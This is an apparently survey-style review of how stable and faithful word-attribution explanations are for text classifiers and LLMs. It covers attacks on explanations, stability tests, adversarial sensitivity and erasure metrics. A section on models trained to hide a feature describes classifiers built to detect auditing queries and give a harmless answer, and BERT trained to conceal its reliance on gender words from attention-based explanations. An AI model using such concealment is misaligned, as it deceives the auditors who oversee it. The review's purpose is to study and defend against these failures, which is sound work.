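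$$s_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}}\; d\left[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\tilde{s}) = F(s)$$

where $A$ gives the attribution scores for a text, $F$ gives its label, and $d$ is the distance between two sets of scores. They calculate the distance from the Pearson correlation $r$ between the scores, as $d = 1 - (r+1)/2$. It is 0 for a correlation of 1 and 1 for a correlation of −1.

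The search works like TextFooler's, but the program ranks words and chooses among up to 15 near-synonyms by how much each one changes the attribution. It rejects any replacement that changes the label, and stops when it has replaced a set share of the words. It requires access to the labels and explanations, but not to the model's inner workings.

Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets, six kinds of classifier (including BERT and RoBERTa) and three attribution methods. One method uses attention weights. The other two, saliency maps and Integrated Gradients, use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. In every combination, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did. For the gradient methods, no kind of classifier was clearly more robust than the others. Attention weights were more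 robust in BERT-like models than in older designs.

In one example, a news item about a possible American military base in Romania, the correlation fell to −0.07 while the model's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But an edit that preserves the label can still change the meaning. One of the edits here replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The item is still world news, but it's now about someone else, so perhaps the explanation should change.

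An attacker may not need access to the target. Edits designed for one model and attribution method also disturbed others, though much less than edits tailored to them. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled lists of common replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", and found that applying them to new texts without querying any model still lowered the correlation.

Their later attack takes the size of the edit into account. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

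$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\left[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\right]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

The label must again stay the same. A high $k$ means that a tiny edit can change the explanation a lot, so robustness is low. The new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, takes its replacement words from a model trained to fill in blanks. It changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key", which reduced the correlation to −0.05. TextExplanationFooler had produced "newspaper the delete key", a clumsier edit that left the correlation at 0.6. For most combinations of classifier and attribution method, the new attack's estimates of $k$ over the tested range were 30% to 150% higher than TextExplanationFooler's, depending on how the researchers measured the change in the text. The estimates were higher both because the edits were smoother and because the explanations changed more.

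A word that fits the blank may still mean something different from the original. The new attack also changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers" in a sports story. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) tried a similar blank-filling method but dropped it because it often suggested words unrelated to the original. They used near-synonyms instead, along with three other kinds of edit.

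The attacks targeted a RoBERTa classifier with 94% accuracy on 872 short excerpts from film reviews, and Integrated Gradients supplied the explanations. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the similarity between the old and new attributions fell below a threshold.

| Edit | Average words changed | Label changed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 4.3% | 86.0% |
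| Synonym | 1.6 | 9.0% | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 5.5% | 32.1% |

The 86% is less alarming than it looks. The misspelling attack changed the word with the highest score, whereas the deletion attack removed words with the lowest scores, so the table doesn't compare typos with deletions fairly. Once "astounding" has become "astoumding", a classifier may well rely more on the rest of the sentence, and the attribution should change. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the scores spread to other words for this reason.

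Burger and colleagues designed an attack on LIME, XAIFooler, that leaves the top-ranked words alone. In a patient's description of symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted illness stayed the same, but "joint" fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation. Overall, XAIFooler changed LIME's explanations much more than the attacks they compared it with. Explanations can therefore change a great deal even when the edit doesn't touch the words they highlight.

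All of these programs search for damaging edits, so their success rates are closer to a worst case than to what happens in everyday use. The rates also come from tests on classifiers that are small by today's standards.

### Ordinary edits on encoders and LLMs

In April 2026, researchers at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, published a comparison that used random edits instead of a search. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two encoder classifiers and four LLMs on film-review snippets (SST-2), news items from four topics (AG News) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). The researchers prompted the LLMs for the label and read the label probabilities from each model's distribution over the next token.

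The six kinds of edit were swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Character and word edits changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. This gave 18 set-ups, which the researchers applied to 200 texts for each of the 18 pairs of model and dataset, making 64,800 cases. They scored the words by leave-one-out in every case.

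| Model | Parameters | SST-2 flip rate | AG News flip rate | IMDB flip rate | Mean flip rate | Label unchanged | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 99.2% | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 100.0% | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 96.1% | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 96.3% | 0.850 |
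| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 96.8% | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 98.5% | 0.894 |

The mean flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 73% lower, at 0.125, for the LLMs. The encoders kept their labels in at least 99% of cases on average, but the most important word changed in nearly half. Zhang and colleagues call this an "Inconsistency Paradox" and report that auditors objected to it in practice, because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for flagging a record as a risk.

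Among cases where the label stayed the same, the encoders' flip rates were still 0.471 and 0.465, and the LLMs' ranged from 0.075 to 0.133. The encoders' explanations were also unstable with LIME. On 180 BERT cases from SST-2, LIME's flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the 70-billion-parameter model for audits, even though they estimate its explanations cost 636 times as much as BERT's. Explanations from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters cost 64 times as much as BERT's. Whether paying more yields more stable explanations depends on what caused the gap in stability.

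### What could explain the gap

Architecture is one possible explanation for the gap between the encoders and the LLMs, but the two groups also differ in size. The smallest LLM has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. In both LLM families the bigger model had the lower mean flip rate, so size may account for some or all of the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a clean test would need smaller LLMs or larger encoders. The encoders were also fine-tuned, while the LLMs were given a prompt, and the two groups ran on different software.

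The encoders' labels are suspiciously steady. RoBERTa's consistency rounds to 100.0% on all three datasets, even when the program deleted a fifth of the characters, which would alter about two-thirds of five-letter words ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$). Atmakuri and colleagues found that much lighter edits changed a RoBERTa classifier's label in 1.2% to 9.0% of cases, even though their edits came from a search designed to change the explanation while keeping the label. A classifier that gave almost every text the same label would also be perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their encoders on these datasets, so their results can't rule this out.

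The differences between kinds of edit are even harder to explain, and they make the average of 0.470 a poor guide to any particular edit. Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83.4% of cases, and shuffling words did so in 69.2%, but synonyms and back-translation changed it in only about 3%. For the LLMs, the figures were 19.8% for deletion, 22.1% for shuffling and about 2% for synonyms and back-translation.

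Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to meaning, which synonyms and translation preserve and deletion can destroy. This probably explains part of the difference. Deleting words also produces the broken text that makes leave-one-out unreliable, and leave-one-out then breaks the text further by removing another word. But random deletion at these rates removes the top word itself in only about 12% of cases, too few to explain the 83%. Character edits are also hard to explain by a loss of meaning. People can read through many typos, yet the overall average implies that character edits changed the encoders' top word roughly 60% of the time.

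The published formula for the flip rate suggests another explanation, because it identifies the top word by its position in the text, although the accompanying description refers to the word itself. Suppose "superb" is the top word in "The plot drags, but the acting is superb". If the program deletes "plot", "superb" moves from position eight to seven, and the formula counts a flip even though "superb" is still the most important word. This would happen constantly in long texts. If the top word is in the middle of a 200-word review and the program deletes ten random words, the chance that none of them comes earlier is about one in a thousand. Synonym replacement rarely changes positions, which would fit its low flip rate.

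The back-translation result is harder to explain. Translating a long review into German and back normally changes the number of words or their order, so comparing positions should produce many flips. A rate of 3% would make sense if most of the texts came back almost unchanged, or if the program matched words in a way the formula omits. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the translation altered the texts.

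Other evidence suggests that rewording does affect attributions. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested three encoder classifiers with SHAP, a method that averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Its stability score was 9% to 23% lower for paraphrased text in all 12 comparisons, though this score isn't comparable with a flip rate.

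### When no word matters

Tied scores could also make the LLMs look more stable than they are, though this is an inference from the published method, not a finding by Zhang and colleagues. When several words tie for the highest importance, their program picks one by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost.

Suppose an LLM gives "positive" a probability that rounds to 1.000 for a glowing review, and the probability still rounds to 1.000 whichever word the program deletes. Every word then has an importance score of zero, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the first word, perhaps "The". After a typo later in the review, every score is still zero and the program chooses "The" again. The flip rate then indicates perfect stability, even though the explanation contains no information. Top-5 overlap wouldn't reveal the problem either if the program filled the other places by the same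 rule, because the list would be the first five words both times.

Ties would also help explain why the LLMs did so well when the program deleted words. If the flip rate compares positions, a top word in the middle of a long text almost always counts as a flip, for LLMs and encoders alike, because deleting any earlier word shifts its position. The first word usually keeps its position. A deletion flip rate of 19.8% would then be hard to reach unless the LLMs' top words were often near the start of the text.

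Language models are often nearly certain of their predictions. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) suggests that classifiers can learn to put almost all the probability on one label because their training rewards it. Repeated cues further reduce the effect of removing any one cue. Wallace and colleagues describe a positive review that contains four expressions of praise, so removing one hardly affects the model's support for the label. They saw this with a variant of leave-one-out that replaces the model's probability with a comparison to its training examples, but the same logic applies when the probability is close to 1.

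Encoders can be nearly certain too, so ties can explain the gap only if encoders have fewer of them. Numerical precision could make ties rarer for encoders. An encoder might give 0.999981 without one word and 0.999979 without another. These scores aren't tied, but they differ by only two millionths, so almost any edit could change which word ranks first. If the LLMs' probabilities had fewer digits, scores this close would be tied, and encoders would look less stable than LLMs even if both were equally certain. The published results don't show whether this happened.

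Zhang and colleagues recognised that very high confidence might distort their results, and they offered the filter for unchanged labels as a check. But the filter keeps near-certain cases, because their labels are the least likely to change.

Better checks would take little effort. Researchers could count the ties, report where in the text the top words fall, and leave out texts where no single deletion lowers the probability by at least, for example, 0.01. If the software returns enough digits, they could also measure importance in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which separates probabilities that are all close to 1 (it is about 4.6 for 0.99 and 9.2 for 0.9999). Until someone runs such checks, the claim that LLMs have more stable explanations is plausible but unproven, and weak grounds for paying 64 or 636 times as much. The earlier attacks independently support the more basic finding that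 an encoder's explanation can change while its label doesn't.

### Attribution when an LLM writes the answer

When an LLM writes a longer answer, an attribution can point to earlier parts of that answer as well as to the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the French word "noir". An attribution to the words the model has just written can be a correct answer to why it generated "noir" at that point, but if the question is which input word accounts for the meaning of "noir", the attribution should point to "black". The same attribution method gives different scores for the two questions, so two attributions can differ although neither is unstable. A stability test on generated text therefore has to keep the question fixed.

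Long prompts are another difficulty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a short message in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In one prompt, the message said that the password for the zone of Hagazin was "Yin", and the model had to supply the password. After checking that the model had answered correctly, the researchers measured how much of the attribution went to the parts that mattered:

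$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the system prompt, message and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

The system prompt is the general instruction at the start. The rest of the text was irrelevant by design, so an ideal method would have a ratio close to 1.

On Mistral 7B, the best of six existing methods gave the relevant parts of the prompt only 20.4% of the total score when the prompt was about 1,000 tokens long, and 5.6% at 10,000 tokens. Much of the rest went to punctuation and common words like "the". The methods would look somewhat better to a user who reads only the top few words, because the totals include tiny scores that add up over thousands of tokens. The relevant parts made up 0.72% of the longest prompts, so each relevant token still scored about eight times as much as an irrelevant one on average.

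The researchers' own method, Attention Bias Optimization, looks for the smallest boost to the model's attention that makes the answer more likely, and scores each token by the boost it receives. It raised the hit ratio to 45.3% at 1,000 tokens and 15.4% at 10,000, but most of the score still went to irrelevant text. The tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 2 from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

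The test measures whether an attribution is accurate, not whether it is stable, and an inaccurate method could make the same mistakes after every small edit. However, the new method runs a separate optimisation for every prompt, and the researchers warn that this adds variation between runs, as random sampling does for LIME.

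## Is a stable explanation a faithful one?

Researchers often treat an unstable explanation as an unfaithful one. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, lists stability under small edits among its measures of faithfulness. This makes sense only if the model reasons the same way about two similar texts that get the same label. If its reasoning differs, a faithful explanation may have to differ too.

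Jacovi and Goldberg word this premise as an "if and only if", which combines two claims about similar inputs:

$$\text{same label} \Rightarrow \text{similar reasoning} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{different label} \Rightarrow \text{different reasoning}$$

A stability test relies only on the claim about texts with the same label, and that claim can be false for a model even when the other claim is true. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether the premise is true.

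### When the premise fails

An explainer that always highlights the first word has a flip rate of zero for every model, because its output doesn't depend on the model. Perfect stability is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If a typo in "superb" makes a classifier rely on "but" instead while still predicting the same label, a faithful attribution has to move to "but" too, and a stability test would penalise that change.

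Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that models do switch cues like this. They built a model whose cues are visible, because they couldn't rely on an ordinary explainer to detect the switch when the reliability of explainers was in dispute. One part of the model selects about a fifth of the words in a film-review snippet, and the other part sees only those words and outputs the label. The model was right 85.6% of the time on SST-2.

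They then adapted TextFooler to change the selection as much as possible while keeping the label. When the program could replace 10% of the words with near-synonyms, it found versions of 31.8% of the snippets in which the model selected none of the words it had originally selected, even counting a synonym as the same word. At 20%, the figure was 50.5%. The selections overlapped more on a task about pairs of sentences, where the model selected 40% of the words.

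These figures come from a search for bad cases, and a fifth of a short snippet may be only three or four words. A model restricted to so few words may also switch cues more abruptly than BERT, which uses every word in the snippet. The experiment shows that a model can change its cues while keeping its label, but not how often ordinary typos cause this.

Ju and colleagues add that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. If two labels are equally likely, a model that picked its second answer at random would repeat its first answer half the time. They suggest running stability tests on models with better defences against adversarial inputs and leaving out low-confidence predictions, so that an unchanged label is more likely to reflect unchanged reasoning.

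### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett reverse the stability test. They look for small edits that change the label, and penalize the explainer if its explanation stays the same. They call the property being tested adversarial sensitivity and measure it in five steps.

1. Attack the model until its label changes. One attack replaces words with near-synonyms, following TextFooler. Another misspells words. A third, based on CheckList's invariance tests, changes details such as names, places and numbers.
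2. Keep the altered text only if the model gives its new label a probability of at least 70%.
3. Run the explainer on the original text and on the altered one.
4. Compare the two rankings of words. The distance is the one that TextExplanationFooler uses, but with a rank correlation that can handle lists of different lengths, since a typo may split a word into extra tokens. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones, and unrelated rankings give about 0.5.
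5. Average the distances. A low average suggests that the explainer missed a change in the model's reasoning.

Manna and Sett use the 70% threshold to exclude altered texts that are too unlike the training data. The threshold also helps exclude cases where the label flips with hardly any change in the reasoning, such as when its probability slips from 0.51 to 0.49. With two labels, the original label's probability must fall from above 0.5 to 0.3 or less.

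The experiments covered six explainers on BERT and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and variants of the last two that multiply the result by the numbers representing the word. The texts were SST-2 snippets, AG News items and tweets that people had labelled as hateful or not. The table gives the average distances for BERT under the synonym attack.

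| Explainer | SST-2 | AG News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

For BERT on SST-2, Manna and Sett also combined the results of the three attacks into the single ranking that disagrees least with them. This ranking matches the order of the table. The plain gradient came last in every test on both models.

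Some of these results deserve less weight. The BERT classifier for tweets was right only 54.3% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An explanation can be faithful to a bad model, but results from this classifier are weak evidence about models people would want to use. The attack on names and places rarely changed a label, so its averages are based on few texts.

Manna and Sett present the test as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that an explainer that fails it is unfaithful, but one that passes may be unfaithful too. Whether failing the test does show unfaithfulness depends on what the distances measure.

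### What a high score can mean

An explainer that assigned random scores would average about 0.5, far above the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.55 in every BERT test, a range that noise could also produce.

Scores well above 0.5 are odd for a different reason. Under the attack on names and places, LIME reached 0.86 on SST-2, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.72. It would be surprising if changing a name had almost reversed the importance of every word. A likelier explanation is that the two attributions explain different labels. With only two labels, $P(\text{negative}) = 1 - P(\text{positive})$, so leave-one-out importance satisfies

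$$\mathrm{Imp}_{\text{negative}}(w) = -\,\mathrm{Imp}_{\text{positive}}(w)$$

for every word $w$. If "superb" scores +0.35 as a reason for "positive", it scores −0.35 as a reason for "negative". When the label flips and the explainer switches to explaining the new one, the ranking reverses even if each word pushes the model in the same direction as before. LIME and SHAP also work from changes in the output, so the same thing can happen to them.

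The scores fit this account. Every explainer except the plain gradient scored lower on AG News, which has four labels, so evidence against one isn't automatically evidence for another. An explainer that measures the size of a word's influence but not its direction would get no boost from the reversal, which may be why the plain gradient did so badly. Manna and Sett don't report this account as a finding; it is an inference from the pattern of their results. Making the explainer score both texts for the same label would test it.

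### When the two tests disagree

The stability test uses edits that keep the label, and adversarial sensitivity uses edits that change it. The two tests never apply to the same pair of texts, but an explainer can pass one test and fail the other. The table applies both to invented cases.

| Case | Stability test | Adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer always highlights the first word | Pass | Fail |
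| The explainer assigns random scores | Fail | About 0.5 |
| The explainer is faithful, and the model changes cues only when its label changes | Pass | Pass |
| The explainer is faithful, and the model also changes cues after harmless typos | Fail | Pass |

LIME ranked near the top for adversarial sensitivity, but in the stability tests its explanations varied even when the text stayed the same. Some of its apparent sensitivity may come from that same variation.

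One way to remove the noise is to compare edits of the same kind and size, and subtract:

$$\text{net sensitivity} = \bar{d}_{\text{label changed}} - \bar{d}_{\text{label kept}}$$

The explainer that always highlights the first word scores $0 - 0 = 0$, and the random one scores about $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. But this measure would still penalise a faithful explainer whenever the model changes cues and keeps its label. Comparing explanations with each other can't show whether a changed explanation is right. For that, researchers need a model whose cues they know in advance, like the word-selecting model that Ju and colleagues built. They can then check whether the explanation changes when, and only when, the cue does.

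Which test matters also depends on what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between tests to three choices: what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Its case study is the adverse action notice, which tells people why a lender turned them down. An applicant presumably wants to know what would have changed the decision, so edits that reverse it seem more relevant than typos that don't. An auditor who needs the same reason on file for two nearly identical applications might care more about stability.

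### Models trained to hide a feature

The owner of a model may not want a faithful explanation. A lender whose model discriminates by gender, for example, would prefer one that leaves gender out. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) distinguishes attacks that alter the input from attacks that alter the model. When an owner alters the model, the texts an auditor checks can be ordinary.

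LIME and SHAP explain a model by querying it with artificial inputs, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a system that detected whether an input looked real or artificial, then used a biased classifier for the real-looking inputs and a harmless one for the others. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly described the harmless classifier. Their explanations were in a sense accurate for the artificial inputs, but the biased classifier made the real decisions.

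The experiments used tables of data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, not text. The biased classifiers relied only on race or gender. When the harmless classifier used a single decoy feature, the decoy replaced race as LIME's top feature for every test case in the two crime datasets, and replaced gender in 91% of the loan cases. SHAP was harder to fool. The rate of replacement was 84% to 100% with one decoy, and 67% and 71% with two. The systems built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to fool LIME agreed on all of them.

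In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) chose words that a model needed for its task and penalized the model during training whenever it gave those words much attention. The table shows BERT's accuracy on three tasks, with the chosen words' share of attention in brackets.

| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy with the words removed | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
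|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Words that reveal gender | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender of the person in a biography | Words that reveal gender | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Film review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

The film reviews give the clearest evidence. Without the review the model can only guess, so a model that is right 90.9% of the time must be using it, regardless of its attention weights. Hiding a feature can lower accuracy, as it did for two simpler models on this task under the penalty.

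Pruthi and colleagues found that models got around the penalty in two ways. Some copied the information to neighbouring words before the step that computes attention. One such model still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases after the researchers set its attention to the gender words to zero. Other models increased the size of the numbers representing the hidden words, so that even a tiny attention weight let enough information through.

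Three graduate students then looked at the highlighting for the surgeon-or-physician task, on a model of an older type than BERT. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original highlighting and 0% with the manipulated highlighting, although the model still used gender. Their rating of whether the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions fell only from 3.00 to 2.67 out of 4. Three people are too few to estimate how often readers would be fooled, but the result shows that manipulated highlighting can hide a bias from people who are explicitly looking for it.

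A stability test wouldn't necessarily catch a manipulated model, because an explanation that always leaves gender out may be stable. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." in a biography is a more promising test. If the model's label changes but the highlighting doesn't, the auditor has evidence of concealment. The changed label is evidence of bias even without an explanation. This test works only if the auditor already suspects the right feature.

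### Replies and defences

Ju and colleagues object that these attacks assume an auditor who can't look inside the model, and that anyone who could inspect its structure would find the extra classifier. They see no good reason to use attribution methods blindly, since a deep model's calculations are hard to understand but can be inspected. That holds for developers studying their own models, but the objection is little help to the people Slack and colleagues had in mind, who are customers and regulators who can only submit inputs and read outputs.

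The attack that Slack and colleagues devised also fails when its detector can't tell artificial inputs from real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers methods for detecting the attack and recovering more accurate explanations, and reports success on several real datasets. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its artificial inputs are more realistic. The paper also advises auditors to limit their query rate to avoid making the model's owner suspicious. It claims to fix only this weakness, and warns that practitioners may still trust explainers too much. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack.

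Using several explainers together may also help. Systems that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Baniecki and Biecek describe evidence from image classifiers that an average of several explanations was harder to manipulate than any one of them. They also report an open debate over whether to repair the explainers or make the models more robust.

### Tests for large language models

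The similar-inputs argument is even weaker when an LLM explains its own answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an LLM may give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Removing a comma can change its answer, so two prompts that look the same to a person may not be similar inputs for the model. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. These objections apply to adversarial sensitivity as well, because if a label can flip between two runs of the same prompt, a flip after an edit may not be caused by the edit. Any such test on LLMs needs repeated runs of the unedited prompt as a baseline.

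*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts that an explanation implies affected the answer with those that did, instead of comparing explanations with each other. To find the concepts that had an effect, a second LLM changes one concept in the question, such as a person's gender, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answers. On a task about social bias, some explanations concealed the bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. This method comes closer to a test where the researcher knows the model's cues in advance, provided that the rewritten question changes only the intended concept.

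*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation is faithful, the predictions should improve. An explainer that always picked the first word would fail this test, however stable it was. The paper reports that LLMs' explanations do improve the predictions, a more favourable result than Matton's. Both results can be right, since an explanation may be informative about most related questions and still omit a bias that affects a few. Predictions could also improve because the explanation teaches the observer something about the subject, which helps whenever the model's next answer is correct. Giving observers an explanation that a different model wrote for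 the same answer would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

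## Can faithfulness be measured on unfamiliar data?

Stability tests and adversarial sensitivity compare explanations with each other. The most common test of faithfulness instead erases words from the text and checks whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. If the highlighted words decided the label, the model should keep the label when given only those words and lose confidence when given only the others. The result depends on how the model handles incomplete text, which can change when the text comes from a new source.

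### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency measures how well a rationale supports the label on its own. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the model's support for the label disappears when someone removes the rationale. Both scores come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use versions that take the model's output for an empty input into account. Let $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label $\hat{y}$ for the full text $x$. The rationale is $R$, the text without it is $x_{\setminus R}$, and the empty input, written 0, has zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The basic scores are

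$$\mathrm{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)\right) \qquad \mathrm{Comp}(R) = \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus R})\right)$$

and the normalised scores are

$$\mathrm{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(R) - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)} \qquad \mathrm{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Comp}(R)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.70 for the rationale alone, 0.60 for the text without the rationale and 0.50 for the empty input. Then $\mathrm{Suff}(R) = 1 - 0.20 = 0.80$, $\mathrm{Suff}(0) = 1 - 0.40 = 0.60$ and $\mathrm{Comp}(R) = 0.30$, so

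$$\mathrm{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{0.80 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.50 \qquad \mathrm{NormComp}(R) = \frac{0.30}{1 - 0.60} = 0.75$$

The full text raises the probability by 0.40 compared with the empty input. The rationale alone produces half of that rise, and removing the rationale from the full text eliminates three quarters of it.

An attribution scores every token, so researchers have to decide how many tokens count as the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras take the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the four results, which is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

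### Scores that rise out of domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned a BERT model on each of six datasets, which they divided into two groups. The first group has two-label datasets of film-review snippets (SST), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews, and the second has three-label datasets of Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each model, without further training, on its own domain and on the other two in its group, which gave 12 out-of-domain pairs.

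The five attribution methods were attention weights, attention weights scaled by their gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLift, which compares the model's internal activity with its activity on an empty input. A baseline gave each word a random score.

Faithfulness scores often rose out of domain, although the researchers expected them to fall as the models' performance did. With scaled attention, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rose in 7 of the 12 pairs. But the random baseline's comprehensiveness rose in 10 of the 12, and its sufficiency in 4. Randomly chosen words can't have become a better explanation, so a rise in the score is not evidence of a more faithful explanation.

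Subtracting the baseline can reverse the picture. The table gives normalised sufficiency for two of the models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scaled attention | Random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| SST | SST | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| SST | IMDB | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The explanations' raw scores improved a lot from Yelp to SST and barely improved from SST to IMDB. Their margin over random words, however, fell by more than half from Yelp to SST and rose considerably from SST to IMDB. Across all 12 pairs, the sufficiency margin grew in six, shrank in five and stayed the same in one, and the counts for comprehensiveness were the same. This experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations generally become more or less faithful on unfamiliar data. To find out whether faithfulness has changed, a developer has to rerun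 both the test and the random-word baseline on each new source.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats the random baseline there. Only scaled attention did so in every test. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments classified pantry reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. DeepLift also scored below random on pantry reviews when the model had been trained on them, so unfamiliar data isn't the only cause of such failures.

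### Margins and ratios

The normalisation may itself raise scores on out-of-domain data. Suppose that erasing some random words lowers the probability by 0.05 in both domains, and that the empty input gives 0.50. If the model gives the full text 0.90 in its own domain, the normalised comprehensiveness is $0.05/0.40 = 0.125$. If its confidence falls to 0.70 in the new domain, the score doubles to $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$, even though erasing the words had the same effect.

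The margin over random words also doubles. If erasing the highlighted words causes a drop of 0.10 in both domains, their score rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and their margin from 0.125 to 0.25. A growing margin is therefore better evidence than a growing score, but it doesn't prove that an explanation has improved. The ratio of the highlighted words' score to the random words' score stays at 2, because the denominator cancels.

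Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) use this ratio in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*. The ratio becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero. The ratio and the margin can also disagree on real data. When the model trained on music reviews in the earlier experiment was applied to pantry reviews, scaled attention's comprehensiveness margin grew from 0.19 to 0.25, but its ratio to random fell from about 2.5 to 2.2.

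Zhao and colleagues studied shifts over time by training BERT on older texts from six datasets, then testing eight attribution methods on texts from the same years and from two later periods. Here too, faithfulness rose or fell depending on the method and the dataset, and did not simply follow the model's performance. Scaled attention again did best, with ratios above 2.16 on both scores in every period of the Yelp data. LIME did not beat the random baseline, although it had ranked near the top for adversarial sensitivity.

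A fair baseline should also erase about as many words as the explanation does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches its random baseline to the average number of tokens erased. An explanation may beat a random baseline only slightly because the model doesn't rely on specific signals. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that faithfulness should be hard to detect in such cases, which may be more common on data the model handles badly.

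### Models that see only the rationale

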